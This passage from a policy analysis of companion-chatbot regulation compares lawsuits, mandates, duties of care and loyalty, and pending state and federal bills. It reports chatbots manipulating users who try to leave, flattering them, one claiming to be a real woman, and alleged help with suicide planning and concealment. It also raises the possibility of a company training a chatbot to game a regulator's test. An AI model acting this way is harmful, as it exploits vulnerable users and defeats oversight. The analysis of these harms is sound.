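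The three-hour interval also misses many heavy users. Someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes five times a day spends over three hours with it, but may never have a continuous session long enough to trigger a reminder. This person would see New York's notice at the start of a conversation once a day, but might never see California's reminder.

### Crisis referrals

Hotline referrals are meant to address acute harm, and their wording seems to matter. Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock tested the effect of wording in 2019 on Koko, an online peer-support service that used software to spot users in crisis. Some users saw a list of crisis services, and others also had a short exchange about their reasons for not calling. The second group was 23% more likely to report having used the services. New York and California both require a referral but leave the wording to the company.

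A referral does little about dependence. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If that is true, the protocol was working as the statutes require while the conversations continued for months. Adam's Law goes further by requiring an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat to notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

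### Pleas to stay

The best experimental evidence about a specific feature concerns how chatbots respond when users say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative farewells in more than a third of the replies they sampled, then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults. When participants tried to end a chat with a companion chatbot, it replied with either an ordinary goodbye or a manipulative tactic, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The manipulative replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

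People who get a plain goodbye mostly leave, so a 14-fold increase may be only a few extra messages. People said they stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. The pushier messages also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app. One of the six apps in the original sample, a wellness companion, used no such tactics, so a company can evidently run a companion without them.

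These experiments measured time spent and messages sent, and did not show that users lost friends. But a ban on such pleas needs less proof than a ban on warmth, because users lose very little when the pleas are removed. From July 2027, California will require reasonable measures to stop chatbots discouraging children from taking breaks or suggesting that children need to return often.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have given adults similar protection. It required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from rewarding any user at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill, and the enacted text doesn't contain that provision.

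### Flattery and human-like behaviour

Flattery may harm relationships in a different way. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one where people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who got the flattering chatbot became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. Training a model on users' ratings would therefore tend to make this problem worse.

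That supports limits on flattery, if a legislature can define it. California will prohibit praise that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context." New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) will ban "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says several of the law's categories don't make clear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

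New York's law is also very broad. It covers almost any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers, and it bans outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a fictional human character or has a professional relationship with the user. Read literally, the law would bar a chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln in a 15-year-old's history lesson or calling itself the student's tutor.

The evidence on making chatbots less human-like is mixed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-avoiding versions left people less attached after a month but no healthier. The trial by OpenAI and MIT compared text with an engaging voice and a neutral one. Both voices at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. A rule requiring neutral voices could therefore fail to protect the heaviest users.

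### Time and memory limits

Most evidence on time limits comes from other technologies. In 2018 Melissa Hunt and colleagues had 143 students either use social media as usual or limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each a day. After three weeks, the students with limits were less lonely and less depressed, though all the students knew which group they were in. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave a random subset of about 2,000 smartphone users a tool for setting their own limits on distracting apps. They cut their use by about 16% over 12 weeks, which suggests that many people use such apps more than they want to.

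Legal time limits have a worse record. In 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days. David Zendle and colleagues examined 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell afterwards. They couldn't separate children's accounts from adults', so a drop among children may not have shown up in the total. The result would look the same, though, if children had evaded the limit by borrowing a parent's account.

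Adam's Law may have another gap, because its two-hour daily limit applies separately to each operator's chatbots. A child who reaches the limit on one app can open another operator's. The limit is still likely to reduce use by children who talk to a single companion, and switching means starting again with a character that knows nothing about them.

Less is known about memory. Eunkyung Jo and colleagues (2024) studied a South Korean service that phones socially isolated people and can recall earlier calls. In 1,252 call logs and nine interviews, they found that memory made the chatbot more familiar and encouraged people to say more about their health. This could help lonely pensioners but be risky for teenagers who depend on a chatbot. The study didn't measure dependence.

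California and New York have different rules on chatbot memory for minors. California requires memory to be off by default but lets a parent turn it back on, with an exception for older teenagers who want to resume a stored conversation. New York bans chatbots from using a minor's health details or personal matters from any earlier session, such as the child's asthma or a grandmother's death, regardless of the parents' wishes.

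### What regulators can find out

Companies could answer many of these open questions from data they already hold. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they measure and monitor their companions' effects on children, and how they make money from engagement. The FTC used its power to conduct studies, which doesn't require it to suspect a violation. Such orders are probably the most valuable source of information an American regulator has, but they are slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and took nearly four years to publish its report.

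In October 2025, Australia's eSafety sent legal notices to four smaller companion chatbot companies, including the makers of Nomi and Chai, asking how they protect children. The FTC's list mostly leaves out companies of this kind.

Routine reports will provide much less information. From July 2027, California operators must report how often they referred users to crisis services and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The statute limits the reports to these items, so they will not cover hours of use, dependence or loneliness. The referral count is also hard to interpret, since a higher count could mean that users are in more distress or that the software is better at detecting it.

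Adam's Law requires more useful documents, but few people will see them. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company that admits children must assess the risks to them, explain its tests and cite the research it relied on. An independent auditor must check the company's compliance by 2029 and every two years afterwards. The company publishes only a high-level summary, and the attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) analysed a version of the bill in May that would have required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits. The enacted law doesn't require one.

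The duty to assess also covers only "severe" psychological harm to a reasonable child. A company that found its chatbot made children slightly lonelier would have no duty under this law to record it. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Character.AI's revenue was always far below that, so a company like it wouldn't need an audit until then.

Outside researchers have few rights to data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most companion apps are far smaller, so researchers mostly have to rely on chats that users donate, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

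### Fixed rules and outcome standards

A company can obey a fixed rule and still defeat its purpose. In August 2025 Reuters reported that a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive impairment had died after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie," a Meta chatbot that insisted it was a real woman. The chat opened with a warning that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the warning off the screen. A rule against claiming to be human would have addressed the problem, and New York and California have now adopted one, but only for minors, so it wouldn't have covered the man who died.

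Rules about specific features can also become outdated as the technology changes. Adam's Law requires companies to turn off push notifications by default, but a companion can reach a child in much the same way by email or text message. New York's legislature anticipated this problem and let the attorney general add to the list of prohibited features by regulation. This keeps the list current, but companies can't know in advance what will be added.

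Regulators could instead set standards for a chatbot's behaviour and let the company decide how to meet them. A regulator could run 10,000 simulated goodbyes and require that the chatbot plead with the user in fewer than 1% of them. This kind of standard still applies when the model changes, and it costs little to check. But a company can train its chatbot to pass the test, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut emissions only under test conditions. A chatbot that stops pleading might also keep people talking in ways the test doesn't cover.

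An outcome standard would regulate the harm itself. For example, it could require that after six months a chatbot's users be no more than 0.05 standard deviations lonelier than a randomly chosen group using a plainer version. As under liability, the company would decide whether to change the chatbot's memory, its flattery or something legislators had not considered.

To write such a standard, a regulator would need most of what a court needs to award damages. It would have to choose a measure of loneliness, although Folk and Dunn got different answers from two of them. It would have to establish general causation by showing what would have happened without the feature. And it would have to value the harm, because 0.05 is the right limit only if preventing a smaller increase would cost more than it is worth. The regulator could skip only specific causation, which would make its task much easier,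 but a state that can't put a value on lost company has no better basis for setting the limit than a jury has for setting an award.

The studies would also have to be large, because detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group, four times as many as for 0.10. OpenAI could recruit that many quickly, but an app with 5,000 users couldn't. A company might also pass the test by turning away lonely customers.

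The law already requires proof before sale for some products. Carolyn Wheeler, whose work is summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*, wants the Food and Drug Administration to treat therapy chatbots as medical devices that must meet standards of safety and effectiveness. Such standards are easier to apply to therapy chatbots than to chatbots meant for friendship, because a therapy chatbot claims to improve a condition that doctors already measure.

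### The case against mandates

The most serious objection is that a rule can help most users while hurting the people who most need company. If a restriction made 95% of users less lonely by 0.02 standard deviations and the most isolated 5% lonelier by 0.5, average loneliness would rise slightly. A trial with a few hundred ordinary volunteers would probably miss both the benefit and the harm.

American laws avoid part of this problem by leaving adults' companions mostly alone, but it remains for isolated teenagers. Under Adam's Law, only a parent with a linked account can relax the limits on time and memory. A 17-year-old who confides in a chatbot because home is hostile is among the least likely to have a parent with a linked account.

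The second objection is that companies will exclude minors. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, opposes the federal GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. In *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, it argues that the ban would deprive minors of AI's educational and expressive benefits. It adds that companies could then operate freely as long as they kept children out, with no pressure to make their products safer for everyone.

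Adam's Law allows minors to use companion chatbots but gives operators a financial reason to exclude them. Operators that do so only have to check ages and explain how, as Eichen and Leong note. An app that earns $1 million a year from minors would exclude them if the safeguards cost $1.5 million. In China, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen removed user-created companions days before new rules began, which affected adults as well as minors, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

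Supporters can reply that exclusion is sometimes the right result, because a companion that can't be made safe for children at a reasonable cost shouldn't be talking to them. That argument holds if the excluded children go back to their friends or to a safer chatbot, but not if they lie about their age and use the adult version without the protections.

Mandates can favour large companies, because the cost of complying doesn't rise much with the number of users. If, hypothetically, the assessments and paperwork cost $500,000 a year, that would be $10 per user for an app with 50,000 users, but less than a cent per American user for ChatGPT. OpenAI's support for Adam's Law fits this pattern. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the law and a parallel bill built on a ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed.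 But OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, and it may have preferred clear rules to unpredictable juries.

Public Knowledge makes a related argument about open-source developers, who can't control how others adapt the models they publish. It opposes AI LEAD, a federal bill that would make developers liable for harm, so its argument counts against lawsuits at least as much as against design rules. It would rather hold the companies that deploy chatbots accountable, and for harm to users of any age. The state laws largely do hold deployers accountable. California's duties fall on whoever makes a companion chatbot available to users, which probably excludes someone who only publishes a model's weights.

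California's exemption for small companies answers the complaint about cost, but it removes the audits that would show whether they follow the rules. Rules matter most for small apps that couldn't pay damages. It would be cheaper for the state to test small companies' chatbots itself. Running simulated goodbyes costs the same whether an app has a thousand users or a hundred million, and the company would only have to supply access.

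## How can rules and lawsuits be combined?

In Shavell's model, a company that faces both a rule and the threat of lawsuits takes the higher of the two levels of care they would each induce. In practice, the result depends on how courts treat the rule in a lawsuit. A legislature can let a breach prove part of the plaintiff's case, make compliance a complete defense, bar lawsuits altogether, or fix damages in advance. These choices change the probability of liability (q), the cost of proof, and the company's incentive to do more than the rule requires.

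| Legal provision | Probability of liability (q) | Cost of proof | Reason to exceed the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach proves negligence | Rises if the breach caused the harm | Falls, because nobody argues about reasonable care | Unchanged |
| Compliance is a full defence | Zero for companies that comply | Falls for the company, which only has to show compliance | None |
| Compliance is a partial defence | Falls for companies that comply | Rises, because both sides also argue about the rule | Weaker |
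| Federal law displaces state suits | Zero for the claims it covers | Irrelevant | None from those suits |
| Fixed damages for each violation | Rises if more people find it worth suing | Falls, because nobody has to value the loss | None, because they punish only breaches |

### When a breach proves negligence

In most American states, someone injured by a breach of a safety law doesn't have to prove separately that the company was careless, a rule called negligence per se. In California, a breach creates a presumption of carelessness, which the company can rebut by showing that it made a reasonable effort to obey the law. In some states, a breach is only evidence for the jury to weigh.

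The law must also be meant to prevent that kind of harm. In an English case from 1874, a shipowner broke an order requiring pens for animals on deck, and the sea washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the plaintiff lost because the order was meant to stop the spread of disease. Similarly, a user who drifted away from friends couldn't rely on a company's failure to keep a suicide protocol.

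Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence in a case costs $100,000. The plaintiff has a 70% chance of proving carelessness and a 50% chance of proving that it caused the harm. A lawyer who takes 40% of the award needs an award of about $714,000 to break even. If the logs contain clear evidence of a breach, the evidence might cost $55,000 and only causation would be in doubt, so the break-even award falls to $275,000. More people with serious injuries could then sue, but a $10,000 claim for lost companionship would still be far too small to break even.

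Because the plaintiff must still prove causation, showing that a company broke a rule helps only if following the rule would have reduced the harm. If reminders every three hours don't make users less lonely, a plaintiff can't blame their loneliness on a company's failure to send them. A ban on chatbots pleading with users who try to leave would be more useful to a plaintiff, because experiments show that the pleas keep people talking.

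A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a claim for injury caused by a violation of its rules as a product defect claim, which would avoid the argument over whether a chatbot is a product. The bill covers any "legally cognizable" injury, so a court would still have to decide whether lost friendships count. It also provides that Section 230 is no defence, but a state can't remove a federal immunity where it applies.

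### When compliance is a defence

American courts usually treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defence, because most such laws set a minimum. Some states give compliance more weight. Colorado presumes a product was not defective if it met the applicable government codes, though a plaintiff can rebut this. For nearly three decades, a Michigan law shielded the makers of federally approved drugs from most injury suits, until the state repealed it in 2023.

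SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law, follows the usual approach. Its duties add to those under other laws, as Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains. An operator that refers suicidal users to a hotline, as the law requires, can therefore still face a negligence claim over the rest of the conversation. If compliance were a full defence, a company that could show 100 referrals, as OpenAI says it can in the Raine case, might end the suit before anyone examined what else the chatbot had said.

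In the earlier chatbot example, with a standard of 2.30 and a q of 0.41, the threat of lawsuits made the high-risk provider spend 3.71, and the average excess cost was 0.27. If compliance were a full defence, that provider would spend only 2.30 and the excess cost would rise to 3.35. If compliance instead halved the damages, the provider would spend 3.02 and the excess cost would be 1.15.

A full defence would do no damage if the regulator set the standard at 4.01, because at that level lawsuits wouldn't push anyone beyond the rule. So the defence is safe when the rule is about as strict as it would have to be without lawsuits. Rules built around periodic reminders and hotline numbers are much less strict than that.

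The argument for a defence is that companies, especially small ones, need to know when they have done enough. As Schwartzstein and Shleifer point out, fear of mistaken verdicts can keep useful services off the market. A narrower defence could provide some certainty while leaving companies open to other claims. For example, a company that passed a regulator's test on how its chatbot says goodbye could be protected from claims about goodbyes but not from claims about memory or flattery.

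### When federal law displaces state suits

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption, and this sometimes blocks ordinary injury suits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a heart procedure, and the Supreme Court held that the patient couldn't sue under state law because federal regulators had approved the device after a detailed review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a musician who had lost part of an arm to sue a drug company, even though regulators had approved the drug's label.

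The device statute overrides state "requirements," which the court read to include the duties that judges enforce in injury suits, while the prescription drug statute has no such clause. A federal chatbot law that overrides state "requirements" could therefore end cases like the Raines', even if its sponsors spoke only of replacing a patchwork of state statutes.

Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. A single national rule spares companies the expense of following many inconsistent ones, but overriding state law makes sense only if the federal rule that replaces it works. In the chatbot example, having neither a rule nor lawsuits costs about eleven times as much as the uniform standard.

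### Fixed damages under SB 243

SB 243 lets a person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes it as the first American chatbot law to expressly give private parties the right to sue.

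The $1,000 minimum spares users one of the hardest tasks in a relational case, putting a dollar value on lost companionship. They must still show an injury and link it to the violation. The term "injury in fact" comes from the law on who may sue, where a small but real harm can be enough. No court has decided in a reported ruling whether seeing friends less often qualifies.

Legal fees may matter more than the minimum. If a losing company must pay the plaintiff's lawyer, the lawyer doesn't depend on a share of a small award. But the lawyer still earns nothing if the plaintiff loses, and in California an award of fees and costs generally doesn't cover the plaintiff's expert witnesses, the main expense in proving causation.

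To deter harm, damages should equal the harm divided by q, the share of victims who recover. A $1,000 minimum is therefore about right if the typical loss is $100 and one victim in ten recovers. At the earlier rough estimate of q for relational harm, 0.0005, a company would expect to pay only 50 cents per harmed user for each violation, so the minimum deters only if it leads many more people to sue.

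It could also deter too much, depending on what counts as one violation. Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints, also sets $1,000 for a negligent violation. In 2023 the state's highest court held that each scan of an employee's finger was a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The legislature then limited each person to one recovery. A chatbot that omitted a required reminder on 100 days might owe a child $1,000 or $100,000, and SB 243's remedies section doesn't make clear which.

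At least two reported suits use the law. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a suit that the parents of a 13-year-old girl filed in November. They allege that she exchanged thousands of messages a month with AI Mode, a Gemini-powered feature of Google search, on a school computer. According to the complaint, the chatbot convinced her that she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and taught her to hide her distress. Her father intervened as she was writing a suicide note.

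The case may test the scope of SB 243. Google could argue that a search feature isn't a companion chatbot as the law defines it, although Eichen and Leong expect the definition to cover some general assistants.

In the other suit, filed in December, a mother alleges that PolyBuzz, a companion app, had sexually explicit conversations with her nine-year-old daughter through a character posing as a classmate. The girl allegedly indicated early on that she was under 13, which matters because SB 243's rule on sexual content applies only to users the operator knows are minors. Focal News' *Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Maker* (2026) reports that the girl needs ongoing therapy.

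Both families also sued for negligence and defective design, and would probably recover many times $1,000 if they won. For them, SB 243 mainly provides legal fees and a specific rule to cite. Fixed damages are meant to make smaller claims than theirs possible.

Other states have followed California, but their laws differ in what users can recover for relational harm. Oregon's law also allows private suits with statutory damages, according to Orrick. Washington's allows private suits in the same way as the state's health-data law, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Suits under the health-data law go through Washington's consumer protection act, which requires an injury to "business or property." A lonely user might therefore recover a subscription fee, but would probably recover nothing if the app was free.

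Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's protections for minors, comes closer to allowing a claim for relational harm. According to California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's authors, families will be able to sue over prohibited outputs, including manipulative ones that foster reliance and isolate children from friends and family, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. The official summaries reproduced by CalMatters (2026) show that the child must have suffered "actual harm" and that the legislature dropped an earlier provision for punitive damages. Because of the six-month gap between the old duties and the new ones, a child in the PolyBuzz girl's position next spring might have no statutory claim.

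Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) lists bills in New York, Virginia and Washington that would also bar companies from using their terms of use to disclaim liability for specific harms to minors. These bills would defeat a clause like the $100 cap that Character.AI allegedly invoked, but they wouldn't help adults.

### A general duty of care

A legislature can also state a broad duty in advance and let courts or regulators decide afterwards whether a company met it. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) proposes a general duty of care that would require companion chatbot providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests.

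They argue that relational harm develops through a pattern of conversation, so no list of banned outputs or vulnerable groups can cover it. Suppose a company notices that a new voice feature keeps many lonely adults talking until 3 a.m. If no specific rule mentions voices, only a general duty would require the company to investigate and respond.

Negligence law already requires reasonable care, so a statutory duty adds something only if it covers more people or more kinds of harm, or if someone else can enforce it. It could protect adults and cover the loss of company, which negligence law mostly excludes when there is no serious distress. If a regulator enforced it, evidence about users as a group might be enough, because nobody would have to prove that the voice feature had isolated a particular person.

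The main difficulty is that companies can't tell in advance what the duty requires. Fraser and colleagues expect providers to press for exact rules. They blame that pressure for Britain's shift from a planned broad duty of care for online platforms to specific rules that protect companies that follow them. Similarly, in California, earlier versions of Adam's Law included a duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, but the final version left it out.

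Fraser and colleagues would keep the specific rules, but complying with them would not by itself satisfy the general duty. They would limit that duty with familiar ideas such as reasonableness, and they leave the details for later work. In the United States, a duty to act in users' "best interests" would also face the vagueness objection that has blocked parts of California's design code.

### A duty of loyalty

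A duty of loyalty concerns whose interests a design serves, while a duty of care concerns whether the company took enough precautions. Lawyers, trustees and financial advisers owe duties of this kind, called fiduciary duties. In the mid-2010s the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed something similar for companies that hold people's personal data. Fraser and colleagues note that Frei and Sparzynski support a version for companion chatbots.

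Suppose a company tests a chatbot that says a plain goodbye against one that pleads with users to stay, finds that the pleading earns an extra $2 million from longer sessions, and adopts it. Under a duty of care, a plaintiff would have to show that the pleas harmed users. Under a duty of loyalty, it might be enough that the company overrode users' evident wish to leave for its own profit. Courts can make a disloyal fiduciary give up its gains even when nobody can prove a loss, so the company might have to pay the $2 million without anyone putting a dollar value on a lost friendship. The strongest argument for a duty of loyalty here is that this remedy avoids measuring h.

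Making the company give up the $2 million doesn't solve the problem that it may never have to. If the chance of having to do so were only one in four, the company would still expect to gain $1.5 million from the pleas.

A harder problem is deciding what loyalty means for a business that earns money from attention. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal in 2019, arguing that managers can't be loyal to users when that conflicts with their duties to shareholders. Almost any feature that people enjoy also keeps them talking, so a court would need to distinguish a warm companion from an exploitative one. A user's own interests may also conflict, since someone can want to talk tonight and wish next month that they had gone out.

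### Lessons from family law

Clare Huntington looks to family law for principles. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, she points out that the law already intervenes in relationships to address unequal power, abuse and neglect. Columbia University says regulators taking this approach might ask whether users can detach, whether the company makes clear that the chatbot's care is synthetic, and whether there are safeguards against over-reliance and coercive or abusive intimacy.

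Family law has long dealt with relationships that people enter willingly and that harm them slowly. It also covers how relationships end, which the other approaches mostly ignore. Divorce law lets people leave but can require a period of notice or support. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a company retiring a companion might have to warn users, give them a copy of their conversations and withdraw the companion gradually. That would address users' grief, for which companies now owe nothing.

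Huntington acknowledges that family law might not be a perfect match. Spouses and parents owe each other duties as individuals, while a chatbot user is dealing with a company that has millions of other customers. Family courts also study one household at a time, and most states no longer let them award damages for lost affection. The question about synthetic care also fits awkwardly with Huntington's view that people become attached to chatbots knowing what they are. The question about detachment is the easiest to turn into a rule, because a regulator can test whether a chatbot lets people leave.

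### How mandates can help lawsuits

The simplest way for a mandate to help plaintiffs is to require companies to keep and share evidence. The complaint against Google alleges that ordinary account holders can see full transcripts of their conversations, but that Google withholds them for student accounts. A law could give users, and parents of young children, a copy of their conversations and a record of which model version and settings produced them. The EU's new product liability directive addresses the same problem by presuming a defect when a company refuses to disclose evidence.

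Stored conversations are also a risk, as the proposed sale of Character.AI's chat histories showed. A safer rule might require the company to keep only technical records for several years and let users decide whether to keep their conversations.

Reports can show who was harmed and how often. Adam's Law requires an incident reporting mechanism overseen by the attorney general. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version would also have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data, but the official summary of the enacted law doesn't mention this. Fraser and colleagues suggest that coroners record when a chatbot was involved in a suicide. Those records would help replace the guesswork in the earlier estimates of q for deaths.

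Independent studies could settle general causation for every plaintiff at once. If a mandated experiment compared users of a warm chatbot with users of a plainer one, families wouldn't each have to pay for that evidence. But if the study found that the warm version raised the risk of severe loneliness only slightly, most plaintiffs couldn't show that it had probably caused their own loneliness. A regulator could still act on the result.

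Requiring companies to carry insurance as a condition of operating gives those with few assets more money to pay damages, but it does nothing for people who never sue, and insurers have so far mostly avoided covering the risk.

A mandate can also reach services when there is nobody practical to sue. Australia's code applies to platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face, and makes them enforce terms requiring their customers to comply with Australian law. Fraser and colleagues recommend copying this rule. The paper discloses that Ciriello has an honorary advisory role with the Australian regulator. The rule could remove a harmful companion model from a major platform, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies.

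### How lawsuits can help mandates

Lawsuits can force companies to reveal what they know, and regulators often need that information to write good rules. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings alleging that Meta had shelved a 2020 study after it found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less lonely, depressed and anxious. Meta said it stopped the study because its method was flawed. The lawsuit let lawmakers learn of a study they had no other way to find.

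Similar claims are now appearing in chatbot cases. According to Columbia University, the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its suicide safeguards months before their son's death by telling the model to "never end the conversation" during discussions of self-harm. The complaint against Google alleges that top executives knew the Gemini model it released in December 2025 was dangerous and rushed it out to catch competitors. Documents or testimony would have to support these allegations, but if they did, legislators would have far more precise evidence of which design decisions to regulate than an annual count of hotline referrals provides.

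Lawsuits often settle before the company's documents become public, as probably happened in the Character.AI cases. The threat of disclosure also discourages companies from studying their own products, because plaintiffs can use a study that finds harm as strong evidence. Companies can't avoid this research if the law requires it, so mandatory research and private lawsuits work better together than separately.

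Private suits also enforce rules that officials don't have time to check. Fraser and colleagues warn that the time, money and stress of litigation can deter victims from suing, so private enforcement can supplement an active regulator but not replace one.

### What Congress is considering

Federal bills differ on whether to use rules or lawsuits and on whether states may keep their own. In the latest reported committee action, in August 2026, a Senate committee advanced four proposals to protect children from addictive design features and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. They compete with a House-passed package that several senators called "toothless."

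Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June. It would create federal duties for chatbot providers, and Curtis named unhealthy emotional dependence among the dangers to children, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The AI LEAD bill would rely on liability instead, and the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors.

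Two broader drafts would override state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would at least add a federal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. How either draft would affect companion chatbots depends on its exceptions and on whether it covers ordinary injury suits. Earlier proposals to override state AI laws have often exempted child safety.

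There were no reports by early December that any of these proposals had become law. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model state bill from the campaign group Fairplay, would let people sue over breaches of its privacy, security and disclosure rules and let regulators enforce it. It would also make companies publish key safety figures. Adam's Law also combines state enforcement with family lawsuits. The Raines welcomed it, and OpenAI supported it despite the new right to sue. Most of the state bills that the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed rely on attorneys general, and a smaller but significant group would add private suits.

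McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google has helped draft state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions. An exempt product would not be subject to the statute's design rules or the private right of action attached to them. Someone in Emma's position could then bring only the ordinary claims for negligence and defective design.
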